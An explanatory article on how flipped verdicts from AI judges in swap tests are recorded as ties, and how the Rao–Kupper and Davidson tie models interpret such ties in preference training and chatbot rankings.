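# Treating order-inconsistent judge verdicts as ties in preference models

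## What is a flipped verdict, and why is it recorded as a tie?

A flipped verdict occurs when an AI judge contradicts itself about the same pair of answers. An AI judge is a language model that a developer asks which of two answers to a prompt is better. Developers often ask twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. A judge that went by content alone would pick the same answer both times, but many judges pick whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, both times, so their choice changes when the order does. Developers commonly record such a pair as a tie.

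Recording flipped verdicts as ties started as a scoring rule for chatbot benchmarks. It matters more now because developers also use AI judges' verdicts as training data, where a tie means that two answers are about equally good.

### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the better one. In the bread pair, an invented example, the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" Answer A explains in three sentences that starch recrystallises fastest at temperatures just above freezing, and recommends the freezer. Answer B is twice as long, gives tips on bread bins and paper bags, and mentions starch only in a vague half-sentence near the end. Most readers would probably call A slightly better, but some would prefer B.

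Human annotators can supply the label, but they are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried strong language models in their place. GPT-4 and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, compared answers to 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Both figures count only cases where both judges picked a clear winner.

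Developers use such labels in two kinds of training. The first uses a reward model, a separate network that gives a numerical score to one answer at a time. Developers train the reward model so that it tends to score the preferred answer in each pair higher, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score well. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

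Both methods usually rest on the same formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a score s and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which depends only on the difference between the scores. Suppose A's true score in the bread pair is 1.2 and B's is 0.8. The difference, which is the quality gap δ, is 0.4, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60, so A should win about 60 comparisons in 100. With a gap of 0, A would win 50, and with a gap of 2, about 88. The gap δ is on the log-odds scale because it is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. Here the odds are 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5 to 1, and the logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.4. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make an observed record of wins and losses most probable.

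In DPO, the developer starts with two copies of one language model, freezes one as the reference and trains the other. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained copy and its probability under the reference. The reward margin d is A's score minus B's, and DPO uses it in place of s_A − s_B in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the preferred answer. The copies start out identical, so d is 0 and the loss on every pair is ln 2, about 0.69. If the label is A, training lowers the loss by making A more probable relative to B.

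The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to a tie, because the probabilities that A wins and that B wins add up to 1. A developer with ties in the data has to remove them, split them between A and B somehow, or use an extension such as the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model, which gives ties their own probability.

### The swap test

To run a swap test on the bread pair, a developer shows the judge the prompt twice, once with answer A first and once with answer B first, and records each verdict. If the judge has to pick a winner each time, there are four possible outcomes.

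| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | What the judge picked | Usual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | answer A twice | A wins |
| B | B | answer B twice | B wins |
| A | B | first position twice | tie |
| B | A | second position twice | tie |

In the top two rows, the judge picks the same answer in both orders. The bottom two rows show flipped verdicts, where the judge picks the same position both times and so chooses a different answer when the order is swapped. A developer records these as ties, which are called recovered ties because the judge never declared them.

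A tie recorded for a flipped verdict is different from a tie the judge declares. The standard prompt of Zheng and colleagues let the judge say that A was better, B was better, or the two were tied. The judges in their study reliably declared ties at least when the two answers were identical. So on a flipped pair in that study, the judge could have declared a tie but named a winner both times.

A judge that is allowed to declare ties can also give a mixed result, preferring A in one order and declaring a tie in the other. Zheng and colleagues count this mixed case as a tie, because they award a win only to an answer that the judge prefers in both orders. Other researchers count it as a win for A. The mixed case is not strictly a flipped verdict, because the judge never names two different winners, but some published inconsistency rates include it.

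### Where the tie rule comes from

Zheng and colleagues briefly introduced the rule as one of two ways to deal with position bias. Their "conservative" approach, which they used in their experiments, is to run the swap test, and if the two results disagree, "we can call it a tie". The alternative is to put the answers in random order and rely on a large number of comparisons to even out the bias. The tie rule keeps a judge from handing out wins that depend on the order, which is reason enough to use it in a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues did not argue that the answers in a flipped pair must be close in quality.

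The one flip that they print in full looks like a close call. The question is about business etiquette in Japan, and the answers come from GPT-3.5 and from Vicuna-13B, an open model of the time. GPT-4 called whichever answer came first more detailed, pointing to the advice on dress code in GPT-3.5's answer and the advice on titles and eye contact in Vicuna's. Both observations are correct. The answers share most of their headings, and each has a couple of items that the other lacks, so "tie" is a fair description. However, this is a single case, which they picked to illustrate position bias.

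When Zheng and colleagues restored the ties and counted inconsistent verdicts among them, GPT-4's agreement with the experts on first-turn questions fell from 85% to 66%, and agreement among the experts fell from 81% to 63%. Part of the drop comes from adding a third label, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 33%. But the number of votes behind the GPT-4 figure also rose from 859 to 1,343, so in more than a third of the comparisons GPT-4, the expert or both had a tie, either declared or assigned because of an inconsistent verdict.

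*From Generation to Judgment*, a later survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), gives the usual justification for the tie label, which is that the judge cannot "confidently distinguish the quality of the candidates". It also reports that developers have widely adopted the swap test in pairwise feedback synthesis, its term for producing preference labels with AI judges, to get more accurate reward signals. It cites three projects but does not say whether they recorded flipped verdicts as ties, averaged the two verdicts or threw the pair away. The survey is good evidence that the swap test has moved from benchmarks into training, but much weaker evidence about how many developers train on the resulting ties.

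The justification also depends on inferring that two answers tie from the judge's inability to separate them. That inference holds only if the judge is good enough that any difference it misses hardly matters.

### The same event as an error

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) treat flipped verdicts in the opposite way in *JudgeBench*, which tests AI judges on 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o, kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. The paired answers are therefore similar in style, and their average lengths are almost the same (562 and 561 tokens, the word fragments that language models process). No pair is a true tie, because one answer is correct and the other is not.

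Tan and colleagues show each judge every pair in both orders and count a flipped verdict as a mistake, because the judge "is either guessing or unable to reliably distinguish between responses". Li and colleagues give nearly the same explanation for labelling a flipped verdict a tie, but they treat the flip as information about the answers, whereas Tan and colleagues treat it as a failure of the judge.

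This scoring is strict enough that a judge that tossed a fair coin at every reading would get both orders right on only 25% of the pairs, and a judge that always named the first position would score zero. Tan and colleagues compare their results with a baseline of 50%, which is the expected score for a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps that guess in both orders. A score under 50% can therefore come from flips as well as from consistent but wrong verdicts. Among the judges in the study that were specially trained for the task, the rate of inconsistency ranged from 18% to 60%.

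The tie rule could go badly wrong on such data. Mistral-7B, a small model, chose the first position in 624 of 700 readings when given a bare prompt that asked only for a label, so it must have picked the first position twice on at least 274 of the 350 pairs. Recording those flips as ties would have marked a right and a wrong answer as equals in more than three quarters of the dataset.

JudgeBench is limited as evidence against the tie rule because Tan and colleagues built its pairs so that ties could not occur. With ordinary chat prompts, two emails or two recipes for lentil soup may well be equally good. JudgeBench shows that flips happen on pairs with a real difference in quality, but it doesn't measure how often they happen on pairs without one.

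### How common flips are now

The oldest rates are of historical interest only. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on pairs of very similar answers, made by running GPT-3.5 twice on the same question. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%.

More recent judges still flip often. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran the swap test on 1,120 pairs and found inconsistency rates of 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. These rates include pairs with a win in one order and a tie in the other, so the share of strict flips may be lower.

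The rate of inconsistency also depends heavily on which answers are compared. In a larger experiment, Feng and colleagues gave thirteen judges 650 questions with six answers each, and had them compare all fifteen pairs per question in both orders. In the easy version, the six answers came from six models of very unequal strength, and inconsistency ranged from 7.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 27.9% for Claude-3-Haiku. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, and inconsistency ranged from 25.0% for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 57.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The hard version is closer to training, where a judge often has to choose between two answers from the same model.

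Human judges are inconsistent too. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge pairs for 50 of the questions, and their verdicts were inconsistent on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Different students saw the two orders, so these figures mix the effect of order with disagreement between people and can't be fairly compared with how often a single judge contradicts itself.

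The newest figures come from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), which audited eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs with a known better answer. In many of the pairs, the worse answer is superficially attractive. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest and weakest judge, flipped on 32.0% of the pairs, while the four releases of the MiniMax M2 series flipped on between 11.7% and 14.7%. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957, so the more accurate judges almost always flipped less.

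That correlation covers only one dataset and two families of models, and Yang and colleagues call it an association without claiming a mechanism. Part of it also follows from how accuracy is calculated. A judge is right in one order and wrong in the other on a flipped pair, so many flips move accuracy toward one half whatever their cause. Neither recent study used the strongest models of late 2026 as judges, and those models may well flip less.

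Still, all eight judges read the same 419 pairs, and the worst judge flipped nearly three times as often as the best. If a flip only meant that two answers were close in quality, the judges should have flipped at similar rates. A flip may instead mean that the answers were too close for that particular judge to tell apart, since a weak judge misses differences that a better one detects. If so, a recovered tie from a weak judge is poor evidence that the answers are equally good.

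Suppose a judge names A when A comes first in the bread pair and B when B comes first. The gap between the answers may be so small that almost anything tips the verdict. Or the judge may have a strong position pull, written b, which is how much coming first helps an answer on the log-odds scale (b is negative if coming second helps). A large enough pull would produce the same flip even if B were plainly wrong. Or the verdicts may be noisy, so that the judge might have given a different verdict on a second reading in the same order. Every flip needs some pull or noise, because a judge with neither would name A both times even at a gap of 0.01. A small gap only lowers the amount needed. The developer records just "tie" in each case, which doesn't show how far closeness, pull or noise contributed to the flip.

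## How do the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models give a tie a probability?

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both keep the scores of the Bradley–Terry model and add a tie parameter ν, which sets how often two equally good answers tie. Ties are most likely when the quality gap δ is zero and become less likely as the gap grows. The models differ in how quickly the tie probability falls, and therefore in how strongly a tie suggests that two answers are close in quality.

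Statisticians devised both models decades before anyone used AI judges, for experiments in which people compare two things at a time and sometimes have no preference. Agresti (1992) gives the examples of wine tasters comparing several chardonnays in pairs and fashion designers judging which of two fabrics feels softer.

The formulas are shorter with strengths than with scores. An answer with score s has strength λ = exp(s), and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

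P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B).

The strengths in the bread pair are about 3.32 and 2.23, which again gives A a 60% chance of winning.

### Rao and Kupper's threshold

Rao and Kupper published their model in 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, retrace the derivation before using the formulas in DPO. Rao and Kupper begin by observing that some judges "may not be able to express any real preference" because they cannot perceive a small difference.

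Suppose a judge perceives the true gap δ plus a random error. The error is as likely to favour A as B and follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve like the normal distribution but with heavier tails. If the judge names A whenever the perceived gap is above zero, the probability of naming A is σ(δ), where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model.

Rao and Kupper add a threshold α, which is zero or more. The judge names A only if the perceived difference is above α, names B only if it is below −α, and declares a tie if it falls in between. A now has to clear a bar that is α higher, and so does B, which gives

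P(A wins) = σ(δ − α)
P(B wins) = σ(−δ − α).

Setting ν = exp(α) and writing the same thing with strengths gives

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + νλ_B)
P(B wins) = λ_B / (λ_B + νλ_A).

In other words, each answer wins as often as it would in the Bradley–Terry model against a rival ν times as strong. These two probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of a tie:

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) λ_A λ_B / [(λ_A + νλ_B)(λ_B + νλ_A)].

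If the threshold is zero, then ν = 1 and the factor ν² − 1 is zero, so ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equally good answers tie with probability (ν − 1) / (ν + 1). At ν = 3 the threshold is ln 3, or about 1.1, and this probability is one half because half of all logistic errors fall between −ln 3 and ln 3. For the bread pair with ν = 3, A wins 33% of the time, B wins 18% of the time and they tie 49% of the time.

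The threshold applies to the difference the judge perceives, which includes the error. A judge can therefore name a winner between two equally good answers if the error is large enough, or declare a tie on a pair with a large gap if the error cancels it. So even in a model where a tie means "I can't tell", a single tie only makes a small gap more likely.

### Davidson's geometric mean

Davidson (1970) started from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce had proposed in 1959. The axiom implies that each item in a set has a strength, and that when someone picks one item from the set, the probability of picking a given item is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, mention that some people call the model Bradley–Terry–Luce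 because of the axiom.

Under the axiom, adding a third answer to the bread pair makes A and B each less likely to win, but A remains 1.5 times as likely to win as B, because the odds between them always equal the ratio of their strengths. Davidson wanted ties to work the same way, taking probability from both answers without changing the odds between them.

His first requirement is therefore that P(A wins) / P(B wins) = λ_A / λ_B, so P(A wins) = kλ_A and P(B wins) = kλ_B for some common factor k.

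His second requirement is that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. With 2ν as the constant of proportionality,

P(tie) = 2ν √(P(A wins) × P(B wins)) = 2νk √(λ_A λ_B).

The three probabilities have to add up to 1, which fixes k and gives

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B))
P(B wins) = λ_B / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B))
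P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_A λ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B)).

At ν = 0 the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Equally good answers tie with probability ν / (1 + ν), which is one half at ν = 1. The factor of 2 is Chen and colleagues' convention. Other statisticians write 2ν as a single parameter, so their value is twice as large for the same data.

The geometric mean has two convenient properties, which Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) set out in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*. First, it has the same units as the strengths, so ν is a pure number and doubling every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged. Second, it makes ties most likely between equally strong answers. Two answers with strengths of 4 have a geometric mean of 4 and a total of 8. Strengths of 1 and 16 have the same geometric mean but a total of 17, so at ν = 1 the probability of a tie is 19% instead of 33%. The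 ordinary average also has the same units as the strengths, but it would make ties equally likely however far apart the strengths were.

In Rao and Kupper's model, a judge declares a tie when the difference it perceives fails to clear a threshold. Davidson derives his formulas from properties he wanted the probabilities to have, without describing how a judge decides. A good fit to Rao and Kupper's formula would therefore be some evidence for a threshold, although other processes could produce similar numbers. A good fit to Davidson's formulas would be less informative about how the judge arrived at its ties.

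The Davidson–Luce model of Firth and colleagues extends Davidson's model to comparisons of more than two items. With three answers there are seven possible results: three outright wins, three two-way ties for first place and one three-way tie. The probability of each result is proportional to the geometric mean of the winners' strengths, multiplied by a tie parameter that depends on how many items share the win. The odds between outright winners still follow Luce's axiom.

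### How the models differ as the gap grows

With ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson, equally good answers tie half the time in both models. The table gives the probabilities in per cent for four gaps, where A is the better answer.

| Gap δ | Rao–Kupper: A wins | B wins | Tie | Davidson: A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 47.5 | 10.9 | 41.5 | 38.7 | 14.3 | 47.0 |
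| 2 | 71.1 | 4.3 | 24.6 | 53.4 | 7.2 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 94.8 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 77.6 | 1.4 | 21.0 |

At a gap of 4, where the Bradley–Terry model gives A a 98% chance of winning, the probability of a tie is still about 1 in 5 under the Davidson model, but about 1 in 22 under the Rao–Kupper model.

This affects what a developer can infer from a tie. Suppose a pair's gap is equally likely to be 0 or 4, and the judge then declares a tie. A gap of 0 is now about 11 times as likely as a gap of 4 under Rao–Kupper, but only 2.4 times as likely under Davidson. If the alternatives are 0 and 2, the ratios are 2.0 and 1.3. A single tie is therefore weak evidence of a small gap under Davidson, and only moderately good evidence under Rao–Kupper unless the alternative is a very large gap.

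One complication is that a gap of 2 doesn't mean quite the same thing in both models, because the scores stretch or shrink to fit the data. A comparison that avoids the scores is possible, because both tie formulas depend on the same product of win probabilities:

Rao–Kupper: P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)
Davidson: P(tie) = 2ν × √(P(A wins) × P(B wins)).

The two models disagree most on lopsided pairs. At the values of ν used in the table, when the weaker answer wins 1% of comparisons, Rao–Kupper predicts ties on about 7% of comparisons and Davidson on 18%. The models make similar predictions on nearly equal pairs. For the bread pair, Davidson gives A 30%, B 20% and a tie 50%, each within three percentage points of Rao–Kupper's prediction.

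### What breaking Luce's axiom costs

The Rao–Kupper model violates Luce's axiom. Dividing its two win probabilities gives

P(A wins) / P(B wins) = (λ_A / λ_B) × (λ_B + νλ_A) / (λ_A + νλ_B).

The axiom allows only the first factor. The second factor equals 1 if the answers are equally strong or if ν = 1, and otherwise it shifts the odds further towards the stronger answer. At ν = 3 and a gap of 1, A wins 4.4 times as often as B, where the axiom requires 2.7 times. At a gap of 2, the figures are 16.5 and 7.4. The threshold causes this because it turns a larger share of the weaker answer's wins into ties. For B to win, the error has to exceed A's advantage by more than the threshold.

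The first drawback of the Rao–Kupper model is that its scores are harder to interpret. In the Bradley–Terry and Davidson models, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds of winning rather than losing, whatever the tie rate, but in Rao–Kupper those odds also depend on the threshold ν. Two judges who agree about every quality gap but have different thresholds would give different odds of A beating B.

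The second problem is that discarding ties can bias the scores. Suppose the judges follow Rao–Kupper with ν = 3, and a developer throws out the ties and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the remaining verdicts. A true gap of 1 would come out as 1.47 and a true gap of 4 as 5.05, so rescaling the scores wouldn't correct the error. If the judges follow Davidson, dropping the ties wastes data but doesn't bias the scores. As Firth and colleagues point out, the probability that A wins given that somebody wins is then exactly the Bradley–Terry probability.

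These points don't show that Davidson's model describes a judge better, because Luce's axiom is an assumption about how choices work, and a judge with a real threshold would violate it. The drawback of Rao–Kupper is inconvenience, which may be worth accepting if ties become rare on lopsided pairs as quickly as Rao–Kupper predicts.

### Fitting the scores and ν together

Developers usually fit both models by maximum likelihood, as with the Bradley–Terry model, but estimate ν along with the scores. For each pair, the developer counts the wins for A, the wins for B and the ties, multiplies each count by the logarithm of the model's probability for that outcome, and adds the results over all pairs. The total is the log-likelihood (apart from a constant), and a computer adjusts the scores and ν to maximize it. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the developer must also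 fix one score or set the average score to zero.

For a single pair, the gap and ν can be calculated by hand. Suppose people judge the bread pair 100 times, and A wins 30 times, B wins 20 times and 50 verdicts are ties. In the Davidson model, the gap is the logarithm of 30/20, or 0.41, and ν is 50 / (2√(30 × 20)), or 1.02. In Rao–Kupper, δ − α must equal the logarithm of 30/70 and −δ − α the logarithm of 20/80, which gives a gap of 0.27 and ν = 3.06. The gap is therefore about a third smaller under Rao–Kupper for the same verdicts.

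Both models reproduce the counts exactly, because each has two unknowns and only two of the three percentages are independent. One pair therefore can't show which model is right. With many pairs, a single value of ν has to account for the ties on both close and lopsided pairs, so one model can fit better than the other.

A tied verdict adds the logarithm of P(tie) to the total. From the two product formulas above, this is

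Rao–Kupper: ln(ν² − 1) + ln P(A wins) + ln P(B wins)
Davidson: ln(2ν) + ½ ln P(A wins) + ½ ln P(B wins).

With ν held fixed, a tie therefore affects the scores in Rao–Kupper like one win for A plus one win for B, and in Davidson like half a win for each. In both cases the tie pulls the two scores together. The remaining term depends only on ν and increases with it, which counteracts the lower probability that a higher ν gives every outright win.

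The half-wins make the Davidson model unusually simple to fit. Firth and colleagues show that maximum likelihood only has to match each item's wins plus half its ties, and the total number of ties. If every pair of items meets equally often, the fitted scores rank the items in the same order as a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν.

The tie parameter ν can only be learned from data that contain ties. In both models, raising ν lowers the probability of every win. If the data contain only wins, the best fit is therefore always the lowest possible value, ν = 1 for Rao–Kupper or ν = 0 for Davidson, and both models reduce to Bradley–Terry. The fit would be the same whether equally good answers never tie or annotators had no option to record a tie. The second case is common. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that annotation guidelines typically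 exclude ties and that no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties existed. Instead of estimating ν, they assumed that equally good items tie half the time, which gives ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson.

Recovered ties would fill this gap in the data, but the fitted ν would then measure how often the judge flips, for whatever reason. If a judge always named the first answer, every swap test would produce a recovered tie, all the fitted scores would be equal, and ν would grow without limit. Neither formula includes the position pull b, although statisticians have developed related models with an order effect. In the standard versions, a strong pull and many close pairs can both raise the tie rate, and ν accounts for whatever part of that rate the scores don't explain.

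### One tie parameter is too few for chatbot votes

The largest test of the two models on judgments of AI answers uses ties that people declared. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted both models to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. As of September 2024, the data covered 129 chatbots, 3,455 different pairings and 1,374,996 votes, 20.4% of them ties. Each chatbot gets one score, so the gap here is the difference in general quality between two chatbots, not between two particular answers.

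With one tie parameter for all pairs, the two models fit almost equally well. The average negative log-likelihood per vote (lower is better) is 1.0095 for Rao–Kupper and 1.0100 for Davidson, which means that Rao–Kupper assigned the actual outcome a typical probability of 36.44% and Davidson 36.42%. This difference barely affects the prediction of any single vote, but over more than a million votes it would be strong statistical evidence for Rao–Kupper if the votes were independent.

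However, neither model predicted the number of ties on particular pairs well. Ameli and colleagues concluded that one tie parameter is not enough and let it vary from pair to pair. A separate parameter for each of the 3,455 pairs could easily fit noise, so they computed each pair's parameter by adding a contribution from each of its two chatbots. Each chatbot has between 1 and 20 adjustable numbers, called tie factors, which the model combines with the opponent's fixed weights. They added the contributions instead of multiplying them because in a product, a low value for one chatbot would remove the other's influence.

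Ameli and colleagues then measured how far the predicted number of ties on each pair was from the actual number, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. They did this on the data used for fitting and on a random tenth of the data, which they had held out. The table shows the typical error, in ties per pair, for the versions without any other extensions. The fitted and held-out figures come from different data, so it is best to compare figures within a column.

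| Tie parameters | Rao–Kupper, fitted data | Rao–Kupper, held-out data | Davidson, fitted data | Davidson, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| 1 factor per chatbot | 99.2 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| 10 factors per chatbot | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| 20 factors per chatbot | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

On the fitted data, 20 factors cut the error about sixfold in both models, but most of that gain disappears on held-out data. There, ten factors roughly halve the error, while 20 clearly overfit and do no better than the original single parameter. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed outcomes, which counts every pair equally, shows even less benefit from adding factors. On held-out data, ten factors leave the divergence almost unchanged for Rao–Kupper (3.17 against 3.16, in hundredths) and reduce it modestly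 for Davidson, from 3.28 to 2.95. Davidson does best with a single factor, at 2.76.

Ameli and colleagues say that their method reduces errors in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude. That figure seems to refer to each chatbot's overall tie rate against all its opponents, where errors on individual pairs can cancel out. For individual pairs, the errors fall about sixfold on the data used to fit the model and at most twofold on new data.

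The choice of tie model also has little effect on the ranking. Ameli and colleagues compared 30 versions of the three models, including Bradley–Terry with ties split into half a win and half a loss. The rank correlation between any two versions was at least 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings, and the top chatbots kept their places in all of them. A developer who only wants to know which chatbot is best can therefore treat ties almost any way, but the choice matters much more to someone who wants to infer a quality gap from a tie.

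For that purpose, the variation in tie rates between pairs is a reason for caution. The original models give two pairs with the same gap in quality the same chance of a tie, which doesn't match the votes. Ameli and colleagues don't say which pairs tie unusually often or why. One plausible reason is that some chatbots write nearly the same answer, which gives a voter little to choose between. When two chatbots are equally good in very different ways, the voter may still prefer one. If so, even a tie that a person declares outright depends on more than the gap in quality.

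## Which tie model do flipped verdicts follow?

Flipped verdicts follow the Rao–Kupper model exactly if the judge makes the same error about a pair in both orders, and the Davidson model exactly if its errors in the two orders are independent. In both cases the position pull b sets the tie parameter, so fitting ν to recovered ties at least partly measures the judge's bias. Real judges probably fall between these two cases. Some may fit neither model, because they ignore the answers on some pairs or their pull varies from pair to pair.

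These results follow algebraically from assumptions about the judge, and a reader can check them by hand. They don't show that any real judge meets those assumptions.

The judge in the algebra has to name a winner at every reading. As in Rao and Kupper's derivation, it perceives the true gap δ plus a random error from the logistic distribution, but it has no threshold. Instead, coming first helps an answer by b. The judge therefore names A if

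δ + b + error > 0, when A comes first
δ − b + error > 0, when B comes first.

In a single reading, the judge names A with probability σ(δ + b) when A comes first and σ(δ − b) when B does. Order effects of this form go back to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI judges, with a separate b for each judge. In the bread pair, where the gap δ is 0.4, a judge with b = 1 names A 80% of the time when A comes first and 35% of the time when B does.

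How often the verdict flips depends on what happens to the error when the order changes.

### The same error in both orders

Suppose the judge misreads a pair in the same way both times. For example, it might overrate answer B for its tips on bread bins, wherever B appears. To name A twice, δ + error has to be greater than both b and −b, so it has to be greater than |b|, the size of the pull. To name B twice, δ + error has to be below −|b|. Anything in between produces a flip. The probabilities are

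P(A twice) = σ(δ − |b|)
P(B twice) = σ(−δ − |b|)

and the remainder is the probability of a flip. This is the Rao–Kupper model with threshold α = |b|, so ν = exp(|b|). With b = 1, the judge names A twice on the bread pair 35% of the time and B twice 20% of the time, and it flips 45% of the time.

This judge responds to any difference, however small, unlike the one Rao and Kupper had in mind, and its "threshold" is just its position pull. Without that pull it would never flip, even on two equally good answers. If a developer fitted ν = 3 to such a judge's recovered ties, the fit would show that its pull is ln 3, or about 1.1, but not how finely it can discriminate.

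It also follows that every flip favours the same position. If b is positive, the judge picks the first position both times on every flipped pair.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a similar decomposition for graded verdicts, but without a random error. It scores verdicts from +2 (first answer much better) to −2 (second answer much better). Each score is the sum of the judge's preference between the answers, which changes sign when their order is swapped, and a constant pull toward one position. Half the difference between the scores from the two orders gives the preference, and half their sum gives the pull.

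Suppose a judge calls A much better when A comes first (+2) and B slightly better when B comes first (+1). The verdict has flipped, but the decomposition gives a preference of 0.5 for A and a pull of 1.5 toward whichever answer comes first. Recording a tie would discard that preference. The decomposition treats the steps between verdicts as equal, and *The Format is the Filter* warns that the decomposition can be distorted near the ends of the scale.

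### Independent errors in the two orders

Now suppose the judge makes a fresh error when the order changes. The probability of each outcome is then the product of two single-reading probabilities. For example, the judge names A twice with probability σ(δ + b) × σ(δ − b). All four products have the same denominator, and cancelling a common factor of exp(δ) from the numerators leaves the proportions

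| Outcome | Proportional to |
|---|---|
| A twice | exp(δ) |
| B twice | exp(−δ) |
| First position twice | exp(b) |
| Second position twice | exp(−b) |

The gap determines how the consistent verdicts divide between A and B, and the pull determines in the same way how the flips divide between the two positions. For the bread pair with b = 1, the probabilities are 28% for a consistent A verdict, 13% for a consistent B verdict, and 52% and 7% for the two kinds of flip.

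Recording both kinds of flip as ties adds the last two rows together, which gives exp(b) + exp(−b), or 2cosh(b). The hyperbolic cosine, cosh(b), is the average of exp(b) and exp(−b). It equals 1 when b is zero and grows with the pull in either direction. So A wins, B wins and ties occur in the proportions

exp(δ) : exp(−δ) : 2cosh(b).

In the Davidson model, if the two scores differ by m, the proportions are exp(m/2) : exp(−m/2) : 2ν. The two sets of proportions match exactly when m = 2δ and ν = cosh(b).

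The special case with no pull already appears in a paper on sports ratings. The Elo system, which rates chess players, counts a draw as half a win but doesn't specify how likely a draw is. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked out which probabilities would justify that rule. If p is the expected score of the home player, the home player wins with probability p², loses with probability (1 − p)² and draws with probability 2p(1 − p). Two independent verdicts that each favor one side with probability p have the same probabilities of agreeing on that side, agreeing on the other or splitting. Szczecinski and Djebbi identify this as Davidson's model with ν = 1 and a doubled margin, in the notation used here, and point out that no Rao–Kupper threshold reproduces it.

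The usual way to add an order effect to Davidson's model gives a different result. As *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains, Davidson and Beaver multiply the strength of whichever item comes first and leave the weight of a tie unchanged. For a single reading, the order effect in their model shifts wins towards the first item. In a swap test, each answer comes first once, so the order effect can't favour A over B and only adds ties.

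#### What ν measures

A judge with independent errors and no position pull has ν = cosh(0) = 1, and it flips on half of all equally good pairs. Any excess over 1 comes from position pull. A pull of 1 gives ν = 1.54, a pull of 2 gives 3.76, and a pull of 3 gives 10.07. Since cosh is never below 1, a fitted ν below 1 would mean that the errors are not fully independent.

Anyone who applies Chen and colleagues' default values to recovered ties is assuming something about the judge. The Davidson default (ν = 1) fits a judge with independent errors and no pull, while the Rao–Kupper default (ν = 3) fits a judge with the same error in both orders and a pull of about 1.1.

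Independent errors alone can't produce flips on more than half of the pairs, whatever the gaps. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses this ceiling to detect position effects. Four older open-weight judges compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders. Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of the pairs, Yi 1.5 on 53.4%, Llama 3.1 on 47.3% and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1%. Under independent errors and a constant pull, Gemma's rate requires a pull of about 2 if the two answers in every pair were equally good, and a larger one if some pairs had a real gap. Yi's rate is only just above the ceiling. The rates for Llama and Qwen could come from noise, a mild pull or both, as Awuni and colleagues note.

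#### The doubled margin

The fitted difference between two scores is 2δ because naming A twice takes two independent verdicts. In the bread pair, a judge with no pull favours A by about 1.5 to 1 in a single reading, so the odds of it naming A twice rather than B twice are the square of that, about 2.2 to 1. These squared odds are the same whatever the pull.

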